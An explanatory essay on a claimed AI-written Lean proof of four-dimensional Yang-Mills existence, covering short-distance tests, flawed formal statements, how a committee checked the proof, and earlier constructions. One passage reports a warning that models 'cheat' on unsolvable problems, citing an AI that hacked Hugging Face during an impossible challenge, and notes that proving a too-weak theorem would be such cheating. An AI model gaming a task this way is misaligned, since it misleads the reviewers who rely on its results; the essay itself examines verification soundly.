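Jaffe and Witten identify the theory by its behaviour at short distances, where asymptotic freedom makes precise predictions. The simplest concerns the correlation C(r) of Tr F² with itself at distance r, after subtracting the square of its average. If a link matrix is exp(aA), then Tr F² is, up to a constant, g² times the sum of the squares of eight nearly free fields. Two such observables bring a factor of g⁴, and the relevant coupling is the one at distance r. To leading order,

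C(r) ≈ K/(r⁸ ln²(1/(rΛ))).

For eight free photons, r⁸C(r) is constant. In SU(3) Yang-Mills theory, r⁸C(r) falls to a quarter of its value when rΛ goes from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶, because ln(1/(rΛ)) doubles. A formal theorem can state this as the limit r⁸ ln²(1/(rΛ)) C(r) → K as r → 0. The constant K depends on the number of gluons and on b₀, so this clause also makes the theorem depend on the group G.

The expansion in g² probably diverges, in which case it has no sum for the theory to equal. Agreement at higher orders can still mean that after any fixed number of terms, the remaining error is much smaller than the last term kept, once r is small enough.

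A generalised free field could copy C(r), logarithm included, so one correlation function is not enough. Jaffe and Witten therefore mention two further predictions. One is an operator product expansion, which replaces two nearby fields with a sum of single fields. Writing O for Tr F² with its average subtracted, it has the form

O(x)O(y) ≈ c₀(r) + c₁(r)O(y) + …,

where r is again the distance between x and y. Up to powers of the logarithm, c₀ grows like 1/r⁸ and c₁ at most like 1/r⁴, and perturbation theory predicts both. Because the expansion holds inside any correlation function, it ties functions of many points to functions of fewer.

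The other is a stress tensor, a local field whose components are the density and flow of energy and momentum. Adding up the energy density over all space must give the Hamiltonian H. A generalised free field with a continuous spread of masses has no such local energy density, so it fails this requirement. Free photons do have a stress tensor, but the sum of its diagonal components is zero. In Yang-Mills theory, quantum effects make this sum proportional to b₀ Tr F² at leading order.

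Readers could disagree about how binding these demands are. Elsewhere in the same text, Jaffe and Witten say they hope mathematicians will one day add the operator product expansion and the stress tensor to the axioms. The formal statement of the prize problem mentions neither, so a lenient reader could accept any interacting limit of lattice Yang-Mills theory. The strict reading seems better, because short-distance behaviour gives "Yang-Mills" a meaning that does not depend on the method of construction. Two people with different constructions could then agree that they had found the same kind of theory.

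### A formal statement that a toy model satisfies

Stating the requirement formally is difficult, even without trying to prove that a theory meets it. In September 2026, reviewers of *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a public collection of formal versions of the seven Clay problems, found that a two-dimensional toy model could satisfy the existence part of the collection's Yang-Mills statement.

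They traced this to several missing or incorrect connections in the statement. It treated the gauge field and its curvature as independent data, so F did not have to equal dA + A∧A. The algebra of the gauge group had no bracket, so there was no way to write the commutator [A_μ, A_ν] that makes gluons interact. Any group could serve as the symmetry group of special relativity, and it did not have to be related to the Hamiltonian. The Hamiltonian should have no upper limit on its energies, but the statement linked it to the spectrum of an operator that has one.

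Even a quantum system with just two independent states, one of energy 0 and one of energy 1, can satisfy such a statement. It has a unique vacuum, no negative energies and a gap. If the gauge field and the symmetry group need not be related to the Hamiltonian, one can add a gauge field for any G and a symmetry group that acts trivially.

In an earlier version, the axiom for a unique vacuum contradicted itself, so no theory could satisfy the definition. Correcting that mistake made existence far too easy to prove. The maintainers have since marked the statement as incomplete and withdrawn it as a target for proofs. They say that writing a faithful replacement would be a substantial project.

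### The committee's stronger tests

OpenAI's theorem had a milder version of this problem. Douglas and colleagues described the theorem as "initially a bit too weak", but the submission passed their stronger tests.

An existence theorem can be weaker than the construction behind it. Anyone who uses a theorem of the form "there is a theory with properties P" knows only that the theory has those properties, and must return to the construction to prove a further one. The committee's result therefore means that OpenAI's construction had properties that the first theorem left out, which is much better than if the construction had needed repair.

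Douglas and colleagues did not describe the individual tests in their statement of 25 November. The examples above indicate what such tests have to exclude:

| Theory that satisfies the axioms | Why it is not Yang-Mills theory | A property that excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| The same free scalar field for every G | It has nothing to do with G | Local fields that match the gauge-invariant polynomials for G |
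| The limit at fixed strong coupling | It contains only the vacuum | A correlation function that varies with distance |
| Free photons, one per gluon | They do not interact | The factor 1/ln²(1/(rΛ)) in C(r) |
| A generalised free field that copies C(r) | Its particles never scatter | The operator product expansion or a stress tensor |
| Yang-Mills theory for another group | It has the wrong gluons | The values of K and b₀ |

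Requiring agreement with perturbation theory at short distances, to all orders and for all local fields, would exclude every theory in the table. If the committee's tests included this requirement, they were as strong as Jaffe and Witten's description. If they required only an interacting limit of the lattice theory, they still excluded every theory in the table except perhaps the last, which using a lattice action for the right group would normally exclude too.

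Jaffe's membership of the committee is some reassurance, because he helped write the description one would use to judge the tests, but other experts may still want a stronger definition. 4gravitons warns that a model is more likely to "cheat" when it faces a problem it cannot yet solve, citing an AI that hacked the website Hugging Face during an impossible hacking challenge. Proving a theorem that is too weak would be an easy way to cheat. Douglas and colleagues do not suggest that this happened, and a model that had merely exploited a weak statement would have been unlikely to pass tests it had not seen.

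### What a Lean check settles

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog for mathematicians, explains what one must check before trusting an AI-written Lean proof.

The post's first example is a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The original theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The formal version says the same for all natural numbers, and Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a solution and the statement is false.

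Anyone who tried to prove the statement would soon discover this mistake. Mistakes that make a statement weaker are more dangerous, because they make the proof easier. The AI company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which states that every such group belongs to a known list. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully, and considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that they are right. If a definition had left out one of the groups, the statement would be false and no proof could exist. By contrast, a proof that Yang-Mills theory exists is little evidence that its definition is complete, because omitting a requirement lets more theories qualify and leaves the theorem true.

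The names used in a Lean proof don't affect what it proves. In *New Member*, Washburn (2025) announced a 9,250-line Lean proof of both halves of the Clay problem. The theorem states that some Hilbert space and gauge field satisfy a condition called "is_pure_su3_ym". Despite its name, the condition requires only what its definition contains, whether or not that describes SU(3) Yang-Mills theory. The mass gap problem was still open in December 2026.

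Mismatches between a paper's main theorem and its Lean code are common enough to look for. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, separate from the Yang-Mills submission, and about 290 of them came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for around 38 of these does not state the paper's main theorem. For a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an open problem since 1960, the code proves Corollary 5.4 instead. OpenAI supplied the code to accompany the papers and never claimed that it always proved the main theorem, but a reader who saw "with Lean code" could easily have assumed that it did.

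The code also has to compile, meaning that Lean must accept all of it, and a long proof can need more memory than an ordinary computer has. Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The author's own computer soon ran out of memory, and the code compiled only on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The author declined to make any claim about the proof until it had compiled.

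A Lean proof can compile and still rest on unproved assumptions. A programmer can write "sorry" in place of a proof, which Lean accepts with a warning, or declare a new axiom. One command lists every axiom on which a theorem depends, including any "sorry". *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* accepts a proof only if this list contains only Lean's three standard axioms, all of which ordinary mathematics uses. The first says that two statements are equal if they imply each other. The second lets one choose an element from any nonempty collection, and the third makes equivalent objects equal when one groups them into classes.

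The command does not reveal assumptions in the theorem's statement. If a theorem says "if the remainder in the action stays bounded, then the continuum limit exists", the command can list no unexpected axioms even though the hardest estimate, the bound on the remainder, is unproved. A definition could also assume the estimate, for example by defining "a lattice Yang-Mills theory" as one whose remainder stays bounded. To find such assumptions, someone has to read the statement and every definition it uses.

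Finally, Lean itself can contain errors. Xena mentions a soundness bug, a flaw that lets Lean accept a false statement, which one of Lean's developers described in an August 2026 post-mortem. The risk is small because the part of Lean that does the final check is short compared with the proofs it checks, and independent programs can recheck the same proof.

### How the committee checked the proof

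The committee checked whether the statements matched, whether their dependencies hid any assumptions, and whether the code compiled. Douglas and colleagues also set out on 3 November to check that the formal proof matched the informal one. This comparison doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, but readers who learn the argument from the written proof need to know that Lean checked the same argument.

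The 1,147-page written proof would take almost four months to read at ten pages a day, and the committee published its assessment fifteen days after OpenAI's announcement. It could reach a firm verdict on the theorem without fully understanding the argument, because a committee can learn what a formal theorem asserts by reading the definitions closely and leaving the rest to Lean. The definitions are usually a small part of the code. In the classification of finite simple groups, the 5,600 crucial lines are about 2 percent of the 250,000 that the statement imports.

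The committee's use of Astra to study the code only partly fits this division of labour. Astra's mistakes about the argument cannot invalidate the theorem, but if Astra misread a definition, Lean would not catch the mistake, and the committee could approve a statement that doesn't mean what it intended. Astra and the model that wrote the proof also come from the same company, so they may be prone to the same mistakes. Antipov does not report whether the committee relied on Astra for the definitions as well as the argument. The stronger tests reduce the risk, because a theory built on a wrong definition would probably have failed at least one.

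Antipov notes that physicists still have to work out which of the model's ideas are new. They need to know this to judge whether the method could work for theories with quarks or at strong coupling, where the mass gap would have to come from. A correct formal proof contains the answer, but nobody has yet read this one in full.

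## How the proof relates to earlier constructions

Before 2026, mathematicians had constructed interacting quantum field theories in two and three spacetime dimensions, but each construction relied on a simplification that is unavailable in four-dimensional Yang-Mills theory.

The most common simplification in earlier constructions is to work in fewer than four dimensions, where the units of g² make the interaction weaken quickly at short distances. In d dimensions, g² has units of length to the power d − 4, so the strength of the Yang-Mills interaction at distance r is roughly g²r^(4−d). In three dimensions, reducing r by a factor of 1,300 therefore weakens the interaction by the same factor. In four dimensions the power of r is zero, and the interaction weakens only logarithmically, through asymptotic freedom. For SU(3), reducing r by a factor of 1,300 then lowers g² only from 1 to 1/2.

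### A quartic field in three dimensions

James Glimm and Arthur Jaffe worked on a scalar field φ with the interaction λφ⁴, whose coupling λ has the same units as g². Jaffe and Witten outline the construction. One removes all waves with a wavenumber above κ from the field, restricts the interaction to a finite volume, and replaces λφ⁴ with

λφ⁴ + ½σφ² + c,

where σ and c depend on κ. The task is to choose σ and c so that the averages converge as κ goes to infinity.

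Units show how many terms σ and c need. In three dimensions λ is an inverse length and σ an inverse length squared, so the first three orders of σ behave like λκ, λ² ln κ and λ³/κ. Only the first two diverge. For c, an inverse length cubed, the divergent terms are λκ², λ²κ and λ³ ln κ. This agrees with Jaffe and Witten's formulas,

σ = αλ + βλ² and c = γλ + δλ² + ελ³.

Five numbers that depend on κ are therefore enough in three dimensions, and α and γ are enough in two. In four dimensions λ is a pure number, so every power of λ brings new divergences.

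The subtractions create a problem of their own. Let v be the average of φ² at a point in the free theory, which is about κ/(2π²) in three dimensions. The first-order subtraction turns λφ⁴ into

λ(φ⁴ − 6vφ² + 3v²) = λ(φ² − 3v)² − 6λv².

The original interaction was never negative, but this one can be as low as −6λv², which goes to minus infinity like −κ². Glimm and Jaffe proved in 1973 that the energy of the full theory still stays bounded below. They divided space and momentum into cells and treated each scale separately, which works because the interaction at scale κ has strength only λ/κ. Joel Feldman and Konrad Osterwalder proved the Wightman axioms and a mass gap for weak coupling in 1976.

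The two-dimensional model also provides a precedent for a non-unique infinite-volume limit. Jaffe and Witten explain that for large λ its finite-volume theory splits into two theories as the volume grows, each of which satisfies all the axioms and has a mass gap.

### Yang-Mills theory in two dimensions

Pure Yang-Mills theory in two dimensions has no gluons. A gluon oscillates at right angles to its motion, and with one dimension of time and one of space there is no such direction.

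Counting variables on a lattice shows why the two-dimensional case is simpler. A square sheet of n by n plaquettes has 2n(n + 1) links. Gauge fixing sets (n + 1)² − 1 of them to the identity, which leaves n², one for each plaquette. One can therefore integrate over the plaquette matrices, which are independent of each other, instead of the link matrices. A four-dimensional box has six plaquettes per site but only about three free links, so its plaquette matrices are not independent.

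We can give each plaquette the weight of a random walk on the group that starts at the identity and lasts for a time g² times the plaquette's area. If we merge two neighbouring plaquettes by integrating over the link between them, the merged plaquette has the weight of a random walk that lasts for the sum of the two times. For U(1), this is just the fact that the variances of independent angles add. The angle for a region of area A has variance g²A, so a Wilson loop around the region has the average exp(−g²A/2) at any lattice spacing.

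In two-dimensional pure Yang-Mills theory, each renormalization group step reproduces the original action exactly, so there is no remainder to estimate. Bringmann and colleagues call this property invariance under subdivision and describe it as very specific to that theory.

In two dimensions, mathematicians first constructed the matrices around all loops directly, without constructing a random gauge field. Ilya Chevyrev constructed the random field on a two-dimensional torus in 2019. His proof uses the axial gauge at large scales, where it removes the field's interaction with itself, and a gauge in which the field is smoother at small scales. This approach does not work when a Higgs field is added, because the axial gauge does not remove the Higgs field's interaction with the gauge field.

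### Abelian gauge fields

A U(1) gauge field interacts only through matter, and the abelian Higgs model couples it to a charged scalar field. David Brydges, Jürg Fröhlich and Erhard Seiler constructed the two-dimensional version around 1980 and proved that it satisfies the Osterwalder-Schrader axioms. When Jaffe and Witten wrote their description of the Yang-Mills problem, it was the only complete example of an interacting gauge theory known to satisfy these axioms.

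Balaban proved ultraviolet stability in three dimensions, and Christopher King built on that work to construct the continuum theory in 1986. King's result is the closest precedent for the 2026 proof because it also went from bounds on a lattice gauge theory to an interacting continuum limit. But King's case was easier, because its gauge group is commutative and its coupling falls as a power of the distance.

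Mathematicians had already taken a lattice gauge theory to the continuum in four dimensions. Bringmann and colleagues recall that Leonard Gross (not David Gross, the committee's chair) proved in 1983 that U(1) lattice gauge theory in three dimensions has a Gaussian limit, and that Bruce Driver extended the analysis to four dimensions in 1987. The limit is Maxwell's theory without charges, so the field does not interact with itself.

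### Stochastic quantization

In 1981, Giorgio Parisi and Yong-Shi Wu proposed constructing a Euclidean theory by letting a single field fluctuate at random for a long time and recording how often it visits each configuration, instead of defining the average over all fields directly. This time is an extra parameter, separate from both real and imaginary time.

For a single number x with energy E(x), the rule is

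dx/dt = −E′(x) + noise.

The first term pulls x towards lower energy, and the noise keeps it from settling there. With suitably normalised noise, the probability density of x approaches one proportional to exp(−2E(x)). For a field, E is half the Euclidean action. If solutions exist for all times and approach a unique equilibrium distribution, one can define the theory as that distribution.

The φ⁴ model suits this method because its force grows with the cube of the field. Without noise and spatial variation, the equation is y′ = −y³, whose solution is

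y(t) = 1/√(1/y(0)² + 2t).

The solution is below 1 at t = 1/2 even if it started at a million, so the noise cannot drive the field to infinity.

No such force acts on a gauge field along gauge transformations, because the action does not change in those directions. The noise keeps pushing the field that way, and nothing smooths or restrains it. Mathematicians get around this by applying a gauge transformation that changes with t, which adds a smoothing term to the equation without affecting any gauge-invariant quantity. Parisi and Wu had hoped for this kind of freedom because they wanted to study gauge theories without fixing a gauge in advance.

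Ajay Chandra, Chevyrev, Martin Hairer and Hao Shen used the approach in 2022 and 2024 to solve the Yang-Mills equation with noise for short times in two and three dimensions. They did not rule out that the solution becomes infinite after a finite time, which would mean there is no equilibrium. Chevyrev and Shen ruled this out for the pure theory in two dimensions in 2023, but their argument used the equilibrium that Chevyrev had already constructed.

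Bringmann, Hairer and colleagues solved the two-dimensional problem with a Higgs field in November 2026, without knowing the equilibrium in advance. They split the gauge field into a smooth part and a rough part. The smooth part evolves without noise, so its action falls. They solve for the rough part over a short time, recombine the two parts and split the field again. They show that the fall in action offsets what the noise adds, which keeps the field under control at all times. To their knowledge, this is the first Euclidean theory of its kind that mathematicians have constructed only by stochastic quantization.

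Jaffe and Witten wrote that extending the results on the two-dimensional abelian Higgs model to a non-abelian group would be "a qualitative advance". The new theorem is a large part of that advance. It establishes a unique equilibrium on a torus, but not the axioms or the mass gap, which have been proved for the abelian model on the whole plane.

The method stops short of four dimensions for the same reason as the others. At distance r, a typical fluctuation of the gauge field has size r^(−(d−2)/2). The smoothing term in the equation is of order A/r² and the cubic term of order A³, so their ratio is

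A³/(A/r²) = A²r² ≈ r^(4−d).

In two and three dimensions the ratio goes to zero at short distances, where the equation behaves like a linear one with small corrections, and the existing theory of these equations depends on this behavior. In four dimensions the ratio stays constant, and the solution would have to include the logarithmic weakening of the coupling. Even in three dimensions, no one had yet constructed a solution for all times.

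### Chatterjee's scaling limit

Chatterjee obtained a continuum limit in every dimension from two upwards for SU(2) lattice Yang-Mills theory with a simplified Higgs field that takes values on the unit sphere in four-dimensional space. SU(2) has the shape of the same sphere, so a gauge transformation can make the Higgs field point in one direction everywhere. The link matrices are then the only remaining variables, and the action has a new term that pulls each of them towards the identity and gives the gauge field a mass.

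In this limit, g goes to zero as a high power of the lattice spacing, while the Higgs term grows stronger so that the mass stays fixed. Every link matrix is then extremely close to the identity. The cubic and quartic terms of the action become so small that they vanish in the limit, even when summed over all lattice sites, leaving a free field with a mass. Bringmann and colleagues report that Rajasekaran, Yakir and Zhou soon extended the result to all compact connected matrix groups.

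The result shows rigorously how a Higgs field can make gauge particles massive, but the particles do not interact. As the lattice spacing a shrinks, 1/g² grows like a power of 1/a rather than like log(1/a), which is the extreme case of the coupling g going to zero too quickly.

Chatterjee's earlier work on the pure lattice theory stops at a similar point. It computes the leading term of ln Z for U(N) in three and four dimensions and finds that it equals the value for a Gaussian theory. This is expected because nearly all the variables on a fine lattice describe short waves, which barely interact. The interaction that distinguishes Yang-Mills theory from free photons is in the smaller terms.

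### A comparison with the four-dimensional programmes

The 2026 proof belongs to the lattice tradition of Balaban and King. The evidence that it draws on Balaban's work is a remark by Bringmann and colleagues, written a week before the Lean proof appeared. They cite OpenAI's announcement, so the connection rests on OpenAI's own account, and they do not identify which estimates the proof takes from Balaban.

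The table compares the proof with the two programmes that had made the most progress in four dimensions. "Implied" again means the property follows from the committee's overall verdict.

| Step | Balaban | Magnen, Rivasseau and Sénéor | The 2026 proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-distance cutoff | Lattice | Momentum cutoff in the continuum | Lattice |
| Bounds that hold as the cutoff shrinks | For the action | For correlation functions of A, partly in outline | Implied |
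| Gauge-invariant correlation functions | No | No | Implied |
| Continuum limit | At most along a subsequence | For the gauge-fixed field, with SU(2) | Yes, with every compact simple group implied |
| Osterwalder-Schrader axioms | Reflection positivity on the lattice only | Neither rotation symmetry nor reflection positivity | Implied, though clustering is unclear |
| All of spacetime | No, a box | No, a box | Implied, but without a unique limit |
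| Mass gap | No | No | No |

The proof completes the step from a bounded action to correlation functions. Jaffe and Witten had expected known methods to extend that far in a box, so a model that carried out the extension would have done something very difficult, but with an approach that experts had already identified.

Jaffe and Witten had presumed that extending the theory from the box to all of spacetime would first require a uniform mass gap. The 2026 proof constructs a theory on all of spacetime without first establishing one. The limit could come from a compactness argument, which would also explain why the proof does not establish uniqueness. In that case, this step may be less new than it looks.

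None of these sources connects the proof with stochastic quantization or with the methods of Magnen, Rivasseau and Sénéor. Chatterjee's limit removes the interaction, so it could not have been the proof's main step.

The Lean proof may also settle whether Balaban's four-dimensional estimates are correct. Specialists had found his papers too long and scattered to verify with confidence. A formal proof can't simply cite a published estimate and has to prove it, so if the 2026 proof uses Balaban's estimates, it contains checked versions of them. Bringmann and colleagues think that a better understanding of Balaban's papers on three dimensions might also help stochastic quantization, so a checked version of his method could be useful beyond this problem.

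### The missing credit

On 25 November Douglas and colleagues reported that "the earlier work on which the construction rests is not properly credited", but did not name the work or its authors.

Balaban is the obvious candidate, but the statement does not establish this. OpenAI's announcement seems to have acknowledged him, since Bringmann and colleagues cite it for the connection to his work. The manuscripts may still not have credited specific arguments to his papers, or they may have left out someone else.

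The missing attribution does not affect whether the theorem is true, but it makes earlier arguments look new and so makes the model's contribution look larger than it is. It also makes the written proof harder to learn from. A reader who knows that a chapter follows an earlier paper can turn to that paper, or to an exposition such as Dimock's, and concentrate on what has changed. Lean does not record where an idea came from, so it cannot supply the missing attribution.

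The committee intends to judge every claimed proof it reviews for fair attribution as well as correctness. It plans to recruit experts for this, which seems necessary because the relevant literature spans four decades and several fields, and few people know all of it.

### Parallel and rival attempts

Ethan Sussman and Levent Alpöge were working on the same problem with AI tools when OpenAI announced its proof. Their work was in a public GitHub repository whose name describes it as an experiment with large language models. 4gravitons describes the work as in progress and reports neither a finished theorem nor a method, so there is no result to compare with OpenAI's.

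Douglas and colleagues have not said who wrote the outside submissions they received, or described the methods and claims. Release of the OpenAI material was left to the committee, but the outside authors may publish their own work at any time. The committee will publish an assessment of each submission it decides to review, but it does not promise to review them all.

At least one rival claim was public before OpenAI's. *Reflection-Positive Construction of a Four-Dimensional SU(N) Yang-Mills Theory with Mass Gap* appeared in June 2026. It argues that all cutoffs in a family that respects both gauge symmetry and reflection in time lead to the same continuum theory. The argument bounds how much the output of one averaging step changes when its input changes, then adds up these changes over all the steps. It also uses a rule, designed to preserve reflection positivity, for choosing among the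 several equivalent potentials that satisfy the Landau gauge condition.

This strategy is reasonable, but the result is conditional. The paper derives a unique continuum limit by assuming reflection positivity, locality, clustering and a regularity condition on the spectrum. Unless the paper states otherwise, its claims apply only to a limit along a chosen subsequence of lattice spacings. Solving the Clay problem requires proving the axioms, so a theorem that assumes several of them leaves much of the existence question unanswered. Clustering is an especially strong assumption in a paper that claims a mass gap in its title, because both concern how correlations behave at large distances.
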